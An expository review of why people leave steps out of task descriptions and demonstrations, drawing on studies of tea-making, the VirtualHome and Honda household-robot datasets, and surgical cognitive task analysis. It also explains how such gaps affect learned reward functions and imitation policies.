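# Omitted steps in human demonstrations and their effect on learned rewards and imitation policies

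## What an omitted step is and why people leave steps out

People can teach a machine an everyday task by describing it in words or by demonstrating it, in which case the machine records the performance as a sequence of situations and actions. An omitted step is an action that is part of doing the task properly but is missing from the description or demonstration. Both tend to omit steps. This seldom causes trouble between people, because the learner has usually done the task, or something like it, and fills in the rest. A machine without that background can learn only from the description or demonstration, and its training may give the missing action no weight.

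In the 1970s, philosophers and psychologists were studying how much people leave unsaid about familiar routines. Their explanations apply just as well when the listener is a robot.

### Tea on a gas hob

Someone with a gas hob wants a household robot to make tea and says, "Boil some water, put a tea bag in a cup, pour the water on and let it brew." Below, each instruction appears next to what the same person does in the kitchen and what a robot would need to know.

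| What the person says | What the person does | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Boil some water | Feels from its weight that the kettle is empty, fills it, puts it on the ring, lights the gas, glances at the flame | How much water to put in; that gas without a flame is dangerous; how to tell that the water is boiling |
| Put a tea bag in a cup | Takes a cup from the cupboard, sees that it is clean, drops in a bag | Where the cups are, and what a dirty one looks like |
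| Pour the water on | Lifts the kettle by the handle, pours, watches the level, stops below the rim | Which parts of the kettle are hot; when to stop |
| Let it brew | Puts the kettle back, turns off the gas, waits, takes out the bag | That the gas has to go off; how long to wait; that the bag comes out |

Even the middle column is a summary. For *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (1999), Land, Mennie and Rusted filmed three people making tea with an electric kettle in a university kitchen. They put the number of separate acts at 40 to 50 in about four minutes. Filling the kettle alone took nine acts, which hardly anyone giving instructions would list: find the kettle, lift it, take off the lid, carry it to the sink, turn on the tap, move the kettle under the water, turn off the tap, put the lid back, and carry the kettle to the worktop.

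### Four ways for a step to go missing

Sometimes a person does a step but doesn't mention it. Our tea-maker filled the kettle at the tap but left this out of the instructions. A camera in the kitchen would have recorded it.

Sometimes a person does a step but the recording misses it. Most recordings of a demonstration capture the movements of hands and objects, and a check by eye or touch leaves little trace in those movements. A camera would probably not have caught the person glancing at the flame or feeling from the kettle's weight that it was empty.

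Sometimes the step is unnecessary. If a flatmate who was cooking on the next ring has already turned the gas off, the tea-maker puts the kettle back and leaves the knob alone. That performance is correct, but it is a bad guide to the next day, when the flatmate is out and the tea-maker has to turn the gas off.

People also leave steps out because they forget them. Steps that come after the goal are easy to forget. For example, someone who has just made tea may answer the phone and leave the gas on.

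All four omissions look the same in the training data because each leaves out an action that should be there, but they need different fixes. Filming the tea-maker shows the kettle being filled, and an eye tracker might record the glance. Neither helps with the gas, which the flatmate turned off, so recovering that step would take demonstrations from other days. If most people forget a step, it will be missing on other days too, and more recordings will only make leaving it out look normal.

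### Saying no more than the listener needs

The standard explanation for why people don't mention some of the steps they perform comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as cooperation in which people expect one another to follow certain maxims. Two of these concern quantity. A speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice saw the same expectation outside conversation. If someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. By that standard, a tea recipe that mentioned turning on the tap or opening the kettle lid would give more information than the reader needs.

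Grice was less sure of the second maxim than of the first. He allowed that saying too much might only waste time, but he also saw that it could mislead, because a hearer may assume the extra information has a point and look for it. In one of his examples, someone is asked how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank, and replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison may be true, but it should have gone without saying, so the listener starts to wonder about the friend.

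Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested whether obvious steps have this effect. Their participants read short stories about routine activities. In one, John comes back from the grocery store and his roommate Susan tells another roommate, "He paid the cashier!" Readers then rated how often they thought John usually pays, on a slider from "never" to "always". Other readers rated the same story without Susan's remark. In the experiment with the exclamation mark, which 700 people completed, readers who saw the remark thought paying was less usual for John than those who did not. The exclamation mark signalled that the remark was deliberate, as did the words "oh yeah, and" in another version. When the sentence ended in a full stop, readers were far less likely to draw the inference. The sliders measure inferences only indirectly,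 and nobody had asked the readers what they had inferred, which was the starting point for a follow-up study, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*

So a tea-maker who announces "and I turned off the gas!" risks sounding like someone who usually doesn't, and leaving the gas out can give a listener a more accurate impression. The weak result for the plain sentence suggests that this risk only partly explains why people leave steps out, since most instructions have no exclamation marks and could mention the gas with little risk to the speaker's reputation. Tedium is probably another major reason. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 things that people generally do in one of five situations, such as a restaurant meal or a visit to the doctor. The instructions made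 clear that they wanted the routine, boring actions. The students still wrote that someone ate his soup, without mentioning that he picked up the spoon, dipped it, lifted it and blew on it. Bower and colleagues attributed this to Grice's principle and guessed that the students had carried habits of speech over into the task. If they are right, asking people to be thorough gets more steps out of them, but those steps are still much less detailed than the arm movements a robot has to make.

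### Shared knowledge

How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows, which the speaker has to guess. Following work by Brown and Dell, Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016), in *Are children flexible speakers?*, separate two kinds of guess. One is about listeners in general. Anybody will assume that a stabbing involved a knife, so a speaker mentions the weapon if it was an icepick. The other is about the particular listener, who may or may not have seen what happened.

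Their experiment measured both. Adults watched short clips of a man doing something with either the usual tool or a strange one, such as watering plants with a watering can or with a hat, and described each clip to a listener. They named the strange tool in 87% of cases and the usual one in 22%. The listener's situation made a smaller difference. Adults named the tool 47% of the time when the listener had also watched the clips, and 64% of the time when the listener was behind a screen and had seen nothing. In a second experiment, adults saw pairs of pictures that differed only in the tool and had to say which picture they meant. They named the usual tool 88% of the time. These percentages are for tools rather than steps, so they do not transfer to tea-making, but people plausibly follow the same pattern there, leaving out what is typical, adjusting only partly for what the listener doesn't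 know, and including the typical thing when the task gives them an obvious reason to.

A person instructing a robot has no such prompt, and may well talk to it as they would to an adult. Expecting this, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) designed a robot in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* that has to work out what the speaker leaves unsaid. If someone says "pour me some water" when a cup, a plate and some peppers are on the table, the robot has to infer that the water goes into the cup.

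Human listeners fill in missing steps without noticing. In another experiment by Bower and colleagues, students read 18 short stories about routines, some about making coffee, tea or hot chocolate, and wrote down what they remembered after a 20-minute break. Between 19% and 31% of the actions they recalled belonged to the routine but weren't in the stories. The share was higher for students who had read more than one story of the same type. A listener who remembers hearing a step that nobody mentioned won't point out that it was missing, so speakers get little practice in spotting their own gaps.

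### Skill that has become automatic

Grice's maxim explains why people leave out steps they could have mentioned. People also leave out steps they do not know they perform. With practice, they can do a task with little conscious attention, such as making tea while thinking about something else.

Land and colleagues found that people check what they are doing throughout such a routine, although psychologists had sometimes supposed that it runs straight from memory. Their three tea-makers wore a head-mounted camera that recorded where they were looking, and the researchers examined about 36,000 frames of video. The tea-makers looked at an object about half a second before they began to handle it, and fewer than 5% of their glances during an action were at anything irrelevant. About a third of the glances at objects had a clear purpose: to locate something for later, direct the hand, guide one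 object onto another, or check a state such as the water level in the kettle. The tea-makers were not aware of this monitoring. They also relied partly on touch. One man adjusted the flow from the tap several times while looking only at the water, and lifted the lid off the teapot while looking elsewhere in the room.

The sample is small, with three people recorded for one session each, but the three records agree closely. They imply that the whole loop of looking, acting and checking becomes automatic. How much mental effort the looking takes is a separate question, and Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* that researchers have rarely examined it. In their study, people made tea and sandwiches while counting backwards.

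When describing the task to a learner, the tea-maker leaves out the glance at the flame because they never knew they made it. The demonstration also omits it unless someone records their eye movements. Greater skill can make this worse, and experts who teach their own subject leave out a good deal.

### What a learner makes of the gap

The effect of an omitted step depends on how the machine learns. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as going to the tap if the kettle is empty or pouring if the water is boiling. A reward function gives situations or actions a numerical score, such as ten points for a finished cup of tea, and the learning system tries to maximise that score.

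In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn more reward under a given reward function. If the person who wrote the reward function left a step out, the system earns no reward for the step itself.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour without using a score. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. It therefore treats a missing step as something people do not do in that situation. If nine recordings in ten show the tea-maker walking away from a lit hob, a policy that copies those frequencies will leave the hob lit nine times in ten, and one that always takes the most likely action will leave it lit every time.

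Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain demonstrated behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator acted more or less sensibly. Suppose turning off the gas takes effort *c* and brings benefit *b*. If a tea-maker leaves the gas on, the method would take this as evidence that *b* is smaller than *c*, but that inference is false if the tea-maker forgot.

### Required and skippable steps

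A step is required if nobody can reach the task's stated goal without it. It is skippable if a person or machine can leave it out and still reach that goal. In making tea, putting water in the kettle is required, while turning off the gas afterwards is skippable. Skippable steps can still be important, and many safety steps are skippable in this sense.

The difference already mattered to early work on how computers might understand stories. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank described knowledge of a routine as a "script", a chain in which each action creates the conditions for the next. The chain lets a reader work backwards from a later action to an omitted one. If John ate a hamburger in a restaurant, he must have got hold of it somehow. But a reader can't infer in the same way that John paid. Schank counted paying as one of the two parts that define the restaurant script, yet it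 comes after eating, and a customer can achieve the script's stated purpose, to get food and relieve hunger, without it.

Purdy and Riedl, in *Reading Between the Lines*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program. It uses a plot graph, a diagram of events and their order built by merging many stories of one situation. Given two events from a new story, the program looks for others that could have happened in between. If the later event depends on a missing one, the program normally treats the missing one as certain. It assigns any other candidate only a degree of likelihood. It does not consider what might have happened after the last event in the story, so it infers nothing about the gas from an account that ends with pouring the tea.

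Trial and error makes the same distinction more sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward function gives 10 points for a cup of tea and deducts 0.1 for every action to discourage dawdling, and that twelve actions are enough to make the tea. A robot that performs all twelve scores 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. If it skips filling the kettle, it performs eleven actions, makes no tea and scores −1.1. A robot that keeps trying variations will eventually put water in the kettle, and the jump in its score will keep that step in the policy, even if nobody ever mentioned it. Turning off the gas adds a thirteenth action and lowers the score to 8.7, so further training would tend to remove that step even if the robot had learned it from a demonstration. Without the penalty per action, the two versions would score the same, and training would have no basis for favoring either.

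Whether a step is required depends on the kitchen and the wording of the goal. In a simulator where the tap runs boiling water, lighting the gas is not required, and practice there will not teach it. Turning off the gas matters in a simulator where a forgotten flame can burn the tea towel and lower the score within the same attempt, but only if the attempt continues after the tea is ready. A designer can also make turning off the gas required by rewriting the goal as "a cup of tea and a safe kitchen". However, the designer has to think of the gas to do this, and the habits that led people to leave it out of the instructions are likely to make them leave it out of the goal too. The steps in Kravtchenko and Demberg's stories were chosen to be like turning off the gas. The stories had to make sense without them, so John could fail to pay the cashier, but nobody could play tennis without a racket.

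## Household chores described for people and programmed for robots

Measuring what a description leaves out requires a fuller account of the same task. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) built the clearest such pairing for housework. They wanted programs that could control a character in a simulated home, and eventually a robot in a real one, and they expected everyday descriptions to omit too much for that. So they collected descriptions of chores in ordinary words, then had people turn them into lists of commands that were supposed to contain every step.

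The paper's example is watching television. Someone might say "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa", which leaves out picking up the remote control and sitting down. The paper's sample program has five commands: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on the sofa, watch the television. It also leaves out the remote control, but the character doesn't need one because it walks to the television before switching it on. The program ends with the television still on.

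### How the pairs came about

Puig and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker got a room chosen at random from a list of eight, thought of an activity that might start there, named it and described it in detail. Nobody told them to write for a robot. The researchers assumed the workers wrote as they would to a friend and so probably skipped the commonsense steps.

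In the second stage, workers read these descriptions and rebuilt them as programs. The interface was based on Scratch, a programming language for children in which the user snaps blocks together. Each block stood for an action, such as "walk" or "grab", with slots for the objects involved. The workers had a tutorial and clear instructions to write a program that would get a robot through the activity and would include every step, including any that the description left to common sense. More qualified workers, hired through another site, then checked the data.

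Puig and colleagues chose the 77 blocks by counting verbs in the descriptions, so an action that people seldom mention was less likely to get a block. Workers could type a missing action into a special free-text block, which helped the researchers find blocks worth adding. The final dataset excludes programs that relied on the free-text block, which cut the number of programs by about a quarter, from 1,703 to 1,257.

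### Why 3.2 sentences against 11.6 steps is not an omission rate

The workers wrote 1,814 descriptions, averaging 3.2 sentences and 21.9 words. The finished dataset has 2,821 programs, averaging 11.6 steps. The ratio of sentences to steps is not a sound measure of how much people leave out, although it would suggest that they omit nearly three quarters of a chore.

A single sentence can describe several steps. Puig and colleagues show a worker's one-sentence description of taking a newspaper from the living room table and tossing it. A bare program for this might have five steps: walk to the living room, find the newspaper, grab it, walk to the bin, and put it in. Comparing the number of sentences with the number of steps makes the description 80% incomplete. Checking each step shows that the sentence mentions two of the five, so 60% are missing, and a generous reader might say that naming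 the living room also covers the walk there.

The two averages also cover different material. Workers wrote 1,564 of the 2,821 programs in a later round, for tasks that the researchers had selected. Measuring the omission rate would require matching each description with its own program and counting the steps that the description leaves out. Puig and colleagues do not report that count. Their averages show only that a program is much more detailed than a typical description.

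### Programs with gaps

To check the programs themselves, Puig and colleagues sampled 100 and asked five workers whether each was complete. The workers judged 64% complete, 28% to be missing minor steps, such as walking to a chair before sitting in it, and 8% to be missing crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The 36% judged incomplete comes from a small sample, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 27% to 46%.

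This result suggests that asking people to be thorough is not enough to solve the problem. The programmers knew they were writing for a robot, were told to include obvious steps, and used an interface that made them spell out one action at a time. More than a third of the sampled programs were still missing steps. The instructions may well have helped a great deal, but nobody wrote programs without them, so their effect can't be measured.

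The 64% may also be too high. The raters knew how to sit in a chair and fill a glass, so they could have supplied a missing step as they read, much as Bower and colleagues' students remembered actions that their stories never contained. More importantly, the raters checked only for steps necessary to carry out the task, and both of the paper's examples of gaps are steps of this kind. A program that makes tea and leaves the gas on would therefore count as complete.

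The dataset gives weak evidence about which steps people skip. In the paper's chart of the most common actions, opening ranks above closing, and switching on ranks above switching off. Sitting is tenth, while standing up is thirty-seventh. Some of these differences aren't omissions, since an activity can properly end with someone on the sofa and the lamp on. But we would also expect this pattern if people stop writing once the chore has achieved its purpose.

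### One chore, 69 programs

Puig and colleagues also measured how much people agree about the same chore. They took the longest common subsequence of two programs, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then divided its length by the length of the longer program to get a score between 0 and 1.

An invented six-step program for watching television might be: walk to the living room, grab the remote control, switch on the television, sit on the sofa, watch the television, switch off the television. Three of these steps (switching on, sitting, watching) match the five-step program above in order, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The 128 real programs for watching television had an average score of 0.40. The 69 programs for making coffee averaged only 0.26, with between four and five steps in common. The 42 programs called "clean" averaged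 0.04, presumably because the word covers quite different jobs.

A low score has many possible causes besides omission. People own different coffee machines, and some people add the water before the coffee. The same step can also have two names, as when one person walks to a sofa and another to a couch. The figures do show that no single program can serve as the standard that a description departs from. If one person's program rinses the cup and another's does not, the second person may have forgotten the step or may start with a clean cup.

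Two short accounts of making coffee illustrate this. Puig and colleagues reproduce one. The other appears in Honda's *Commonsense reasoning about task instructions*, a patent for household robots, as an example of what a volunteer might write.

| Step | Worker in VirtualHome | Honda's volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | Yes | No |
| Change the filter | No | Yes |
| Add ground coffee | No | Yes |
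| Add water | No | Yes |
| Switch the machine on | Yes | Yes |
| Wait until it has finished | Yes | No |
| Pour the coffee into a cup | Yes | No |
| Switch the machine off | No | No |

The two accounts share only one step, switching the machine on. The worker's machine may already have been filled, and the volunteer may have thought pouring was too obvious to mention. Merging the accounts would give a usable recipe, but it would still lack a step for switching the machine off.

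### Honda's volunteers and hand-written rules

Honda was collecting such accounts well before VirtualHome. Gupta and Kochenderfer (2004), in *Common Sense Data Acquisition for Indoor Mobile Robots*, describe Open Mind Indoor Common Sense, a website that opened in August 2003 and invited the public to fill in blanks in sentences about homes and offices. A visitor could name the room where a dinner table usually stands, or say what a hanger is for. In one activity, visitors listed the steps of a task, such as watering indoor plants, on a form with room for seven short entries.

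By March 2004 the site had over 400 users and about 29,000 submissions, but only 120 were for tasks, compared with 5,804 for naming objects. Submissions fell to about 2,000 in a contest that put more emphasis on tasks and two other demanding activities, and Gupta and Kochenderfer suggest this was because these entries took more thought and typing. Administrators reviewed every submission and rejected about 10%, mostly for spelling, vagueness, irrelevance, nonsense or obscenity. The listed reasons don't include missing steps, and a form with seven steps would have left too little room for a chore of VirtualHome's average length.

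Honda filled in the missing steps with perhaps ten to twenty hand-written rules. Suppose a volunteer's instructions for making coffee begin with changing the filter and don't mention walking to the kitchen. One rule makes the system look up where filters are usually kept, which is the kitchen. If the system finds that the robot is in a different room, a second rule sends it to the kitchen, since the robot must be in the same room as an object to interact with it. A third rule then takes the robot to the filter.

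The rules work backwards from a listed action, as a reader does with one of Schank's scripts, so they restore only the steps that action requires and never lead the robot to switch the coffee machine off. Volunteers also entered causes and effects in the database, such as a sink filling up when the tap is on, which a system could use to infer that someone should turn off the tap. In the patent, however, causes and effects mostly serve to find a substitute for an action the robot cannot perform, such as tilting a water bottle when it does not know how to "pour water".

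Chen, Ji and colleagues, in *Handling Open Knowledge for Service Robots*, later tested how many tasks a robot could plan using the volunteers' entries, which by then covered 11,615 tasks. They call the entries generally underspecified. The one for throwing something away lists getting the object, finding the trash can and putting the object in it, but leaves out what must be true beforehand and what changes as a result. Their planning program broke each task down into actions the robot already had, such as moving, finding, picking up and opening. It found a workable plan for 50 tasks without the volunteers' steps and for 307 with them, or 2.64% of the total. These figures don't measure omission either, because a robot that cannot pour will fail to make tea even if the instructions are complete. Chen, Ji and colleagues attribute the small gain to sparse knowledge, since each task had only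 its own entry to draw on.

### Training a model on the pairs

A machine might learn from paired descriptions and programs to fill in the steps that descriptions omit, without hand-written rules. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to read a description and write a program one step at a time. The network first learned to predict each step of a worker's program from the description and the correct preceding steps. Then it wrote whole programs, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for overlap with the worker's program, measured by the same score as in the coffee comparison.

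On real chores the network's programs scored 0.387. Reusing the program of the most similar description in the training data scored 0.266, and a random program from that data scored 0.032. The network had clearly learned something about unstated steps, but if its program and the worker's both have twelve steps, a score of 0.387 means that fewer than five match. Part of the shortfall may be ordinary disagreement between people, who matched one another less closely on coffee than the network matched the workers. But the network had an advantage over them, because it saw the description that the worker had translated.

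Rewarding overlap with the worker's program has a mixed effect on skippable steps. If that program turns off the gas, the network earns credit for doing so too, which it would not get from a reward for finished tea alone. But if the worker forgot the gas, the network is penalised for turning it off. Suppose the worker's program has twelve steps and the network reproduces them exactly, for a score of 1. Adding the forgotten step makes the network's program thirteen steps long and lowers the score to 12/13, or about 0.92.

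Puig and colleagues also worked in reverse, generating 5,193 programs automatically from 12 kinds of action and asking people to describe them. The network scored 0.740 on these pairs. People who are looking at a list of steps tend to follow it when they write, and the researchers noticed that people reused the programs' vocabulary in their descriptions. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that omission makes real descriptions hard to translate. It does not isolate omission as the cause, because the generated programs were also more numerous and more uniform than the real ones, which use 75 kinds of action.

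For these simpler programs, the researchers tried adding a small reward of 0.1 if the program could run in the simulator. The share that ran rose from 35.5% to 39.8%. But running is a poor test of completeness. Puig and colleagues point out that short programs run more easily and that an empty one always runs. In one of their animations, a character fetches a magazine and sits on the toilet fully clothed. They list this as a limitation of the simulator, and it shows that a program can run successfully even when the character hasn't done the task properly. Researchers later used VirtualHome to test whether large language models could supply the missing steps.

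### Newer records of speech and action

Robot datasets have grown much larger since then, and many pair language with a recording of the actions. The review *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists ALFRED, with 8,055 demonstrations of simulated household tasks and 25,743 language directives, and DROID, with 76,000 demonstrations by real robots. Even large datasets can have incomplete records. *Generalizable Skill Learning for Construction Robots with Crowdsourced Natural Language Instructions* (2025) found that every coordinate was zero in the 890 "pick up" and 954 "put" actions it examined in ALFRED's training data.

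A larger difficulty is that robot datasets take their descriptions of chores from researchers' plans and operators' recordings. In *MolmoAct* (2025), five full-time operators recorded 10,689 robot movements under strict protocols. The researchers divided chores into subtasks in advance, so "clean up the dishes" became instructions such as putting the bowl in the dishwasher and covering the pot. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) has 32,518 recordings of people steering robots through laundry and other chores, with a language label for every frame. Such labels help teach a robot what "fold" means, but they are much less useful for finding omitted steps because they can only name what happens in the frame. For example, if no operator checks the pockets before loading the washer, the labels won't include that step.

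Two smaller projects are better suited to studying omission. *The Wilhelm Tell Dataset of Affordance Demonstrations* (2025) has about seven hours of video of several people doing common household tasks, filmed from their own viewpoint and from outside. It includes preparations such as clearing or arranging the workspace, which a person giving instructions could easily forget to mention. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan for care providers to teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits to a home. The researchers intend to release the participants' audio along with the robot's movements, video from two viewpoints and written descriptions of the tasks. If the care providers explain what they are doing as they teach, others could compare their words with the recording step by step, which VirtualHome's averages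 do not allow, but this comparison would not reveal steps that the care providers neither mention nor perform.

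## Experts who leave out steps when they teach

Researchers in surgical education have made the step-by-step comparison that VirtualHome lacks, although for hospital procedures rather than chores. They interview several surgeons about one procedure, merge the answers into a single list of steps, and calculate the percentage of those steps that each surgeon mentions when teaching.

### How several experts become one list

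The lists come from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out how people do skilled work, including the thinking that an observer can't see. Researchers may watch the work, ask experts to think aloud, replay a recording and ask about it, or go back over difficult cases (Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2015, *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*). The surgical studies rely mainly on structured interviews.

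Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, give the clearest account of the interview procedure. They studied open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts into the airway through the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, the actions and decisions involved, the conditions for choosing each alternative, and the standards for a successful result. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six corrected versions and sent the result out for another review.

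These questions cover much more than "tell me how you do it". In a similar interview about tea, the researcher might ask how the tea-maker knows that the water is ready, when it would be wrong to light the gas, and what state the kitchen should be in afterwards. The last question would probably lead the tea-maker to mention turning off the gas, which people tend to leave out when asked only for instructions. But the interviewer has to think of asking about the kitchen as well as the tea.

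### Three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a long, flexible tube. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught the procedure to a junior doctor, who only watched. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible.

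After the procedure, each surgeon described it again from memory, and an interviewer who had reviewed the video then asked detailed questions. Sullivan and colleagues used the interviews to make a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions. They then scored the teaching transcripts twice for the 26 steps, first giving credit for saying what to do and then only for explaining how to do it.

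| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average, the surgeons mentioned about half the steps and explained about a third. The second figure is often more relevant for a robot. For example, the checklist includes "Get rid of loops in sigmoid" (the sigmoid is a part of the bowel where the tube tends to coil). A learner who hears only those words is in much the same position as a robot that is told to "fill the kettle" but has never used a tap.

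The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in the main text and 16 in the abstract and appendix. Sixteen is probably right, since 25% and 38% correspond to 4 and 6 decisions out of 16 but not to whole numbers out of 14. With either total, even the most thorough surgeon described fewer than half of the decisions.

The decisions include whether the bowel is clean enough to examine, how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. A camera would record the surgeon pushing the tube, but not the judgement that pushing harder would be dangerous. A learner with both the video and the surgeon's commentary could still lack that judgement. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) raise the same concern about the judgements, analysis and decisions that experts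 leave out, because surgical training depends heavily on experts' descriptions.

A doctor can also inspect the whole bowel without completing several items on the two lists, such as obtaining the patient's consent, checking the equipment beforehand or asking how the patient is coping. Sullivan and colleagues report only totals, so it's unclear whether the surgeons omitted these items more often than those the inspection requires, such as getting the tube past a bend.

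### What questions add to an expert's own account

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) extended the method by separating what surgeons say unprompted from what they say when questioned. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy and then interviewed them. They also interviewed three more surgeons and produced a standard list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

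While teaching, the three experts omitted an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The list had only five decisions, so the 73% represents 11 omissions out of a possible 15, and a couple of extra remarks would have changed it noticeably. The experts said how to perform only 13% of the 27 actions. This omission rate is higher than the one for decisions, and more reliable because it is based on more items.

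Together, these figures mean that the experts covered about 40% of the list when teaching. They covered 44% in the first part of the interview, when they described the operation without prompting, and an average of 66% once the interviewer began to ask questions. The small difference between teaching and unprompted description suggests that the demands of teaching were not the main reason for the gaps. It also fits the explanation that both surgical teams prefer, that years of practice have made much of the work automatic. But the surgeons could still state a good part of the missing material when someone asked about it.

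Even with prompting, the average expert left out a third of the list. Questioning the same expert further might have recovered some of the missing items, but the researchers could also draw on the other surgeons.

### Whether learners do better with the full list

A missing step does no harm if learners can work it out for themselves, and medical students already know a good deal before they learn an operation. To test whether the fuller list made a difference, Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two groups. The 14 in the control group had the usual lesson, with a lecture that included illustrated step-by-step instructions, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice with feedback. The other 12 had the same kind of lesson, but with slides, a script and a practice sheet based on the surgeons' merged list.

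Five surgeons who did not know which group each learner was in then watched the learners operate on a model. The group taught from the merged list averaged 17.75 points out of 19, against 15.14 for the control group. Such a difference would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.006). The two groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test.

The restored steps may not explain the whole gain. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new lesson, so one group had studied the list the examiners used. The groups also had different instructors, and the one who taught from the merged list was among the six surgeons who helped write it. Campbell and colleagues matched the instructors for experience and teaching evaluations, but that doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the list well.

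The learners also rated their confidence on 14 aspects of the operation. The widest gap was in recognising when *not* to operate, at 9.00 out of 10 for the group taught from the list and 5.14 for the control group. Experts often leave out this kind of knowledge, although the control group's lecture did cover it. The result needs some caution because the paper gives group sizes of 10 and 21 for this comparison, while the trial had groups of 12 and 14.

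In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark makes the larger claim that lessons based on good cognitive task analysis increase learning by an average of 45% over current methods of task analysis. Clark also co-authored the colonoscopy study and Campbell and colleagues' trial. Scores in that trial were about 17% higher, but the control group was already earning 80% of the points and had little room to improve. So people with medical training still perform most of the steps correctly after ordinary, incomplete teaching, whereas a robot would have much less knowledge to fill the gaps with.

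### How much each further expert adds

If one expert covers less than half of a procedure, a natural remedy is to consult more experts. In 1994, Chao and Salvendy studied how much each additional expert adds in diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks. Sullivan and colleagues stopped at three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, but they add that nobody yet knew the right number for surgery. The number matters because capturing expertise is slow. They cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of it.

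A few experts might be enough, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each expert's unprompted account covers 44% of a list, as in the cricothyrotomy study, and the experts' gaps are independent. Two accounts would cover about 69% of the list, three 82%, four 90% and five 94%. The second expert adds 25 percentage points and the fifth only 4, so there is little to gain after about the fourth. With prompted accounts at 66% each, the gains shrink sooner, since two would cover 88% and three 96%.

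Real experts are unlikely to fit this assumption. If practice makes the same movements automatic for everyone, experts will tend to leave out the same steps, and the curve will flatten well below 100%. In the colonoscopy study, the three surgeons mentioned 16, 12 and 13 of the 26 steps. Together they could have covered as few as 16 steps (62%), if surgeons B and C mentioned only steps that surgeon A also mentioned, or as many as all 26, if their choices differed enough. Sullivan and colleagues don't report the overlap, which anyone planning to collect more descriptions would want to know.

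A later study of colonoscopy by Zupanc and colleagues suggests that five experts may not always be enough. They recorded 20 experienced doctors thinking aloud during the procedure and interviewed nine of them afterwards with the video playing. They drafted a framework of the necessary skills from the first ten doctors and revised it substantially after analysing all 20. They made further changes after a review by six experts, two of whom had taken part in the recordings. One change was to add awareness of whether the equipment is working correctly as a separate item. Sullivan and colleagues had already included an equipment check in their checklist after interviewing only three surgeons.

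The two studies aren't directly comparable because Zupanc and colleagues were looking for skills, knowledge and attitudes, which are broader than steps, and part of their revision may have come from rereading the transcripts rather than from new information in them. But direct questions in three interviews brought out the equipment check as a separate item, which 20 recordings had not done. Experts can skip this check whenever the equipment works. For steps like this, asking a different question may help more than adding another expert.

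### From the operating theatre to the kitchen

The percentage of steps that surgeons leave out depends on how finely researchers divide the task, and it doesn't show that people leave out half the steps when they explain an everyday task such as making tea. Nazari, Vlieger and colleagues (2018), in *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework*, point out that step-by-step descriptions of the same operation can differ greatly in their steps and in where one step ends and the next begins. For the cricothyrotomy, Campbell and colleagues' checklist has 17 steps, while the 2014 study's list has 46 items. One of the 17 steps, preparing the equipment, consists of testing the cuff on the breathing tube, fitting a guide into the tube and assembling a monitor. A surgeon who says only "prepare the equipment" has omitted no steps if researchers count this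 as one step, but three if they count its parts separately.

Nazari and colleagues propose a common rule to reduce this variation. Under this rule, a step has a goal that the surgeon checks before moving on, and each substep combines an action with a part of the body or an implant, as in cutting a particular vein. The surgeons on their panel supported the rule, though only 20 of the 49 surgeons approached replied in the first round and 22 in the second. Household tasks have no such rule. Land and colleagues counted nine acts in filling a kettle, which most people would call a single act.

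The list of steps also depends on who draws it up. *Skill components of task analysis* treats breaking down a task as a skill, and includes cooking among its examples. In its first experiment, 36 young adults analysed one task before training and five afterwards, and its second experiment recorded eight experienced analysts thinking aloud. The colonoscopy study had only one analyst, so it could not check whether another would have listed the same 26 steps from the same interviews.

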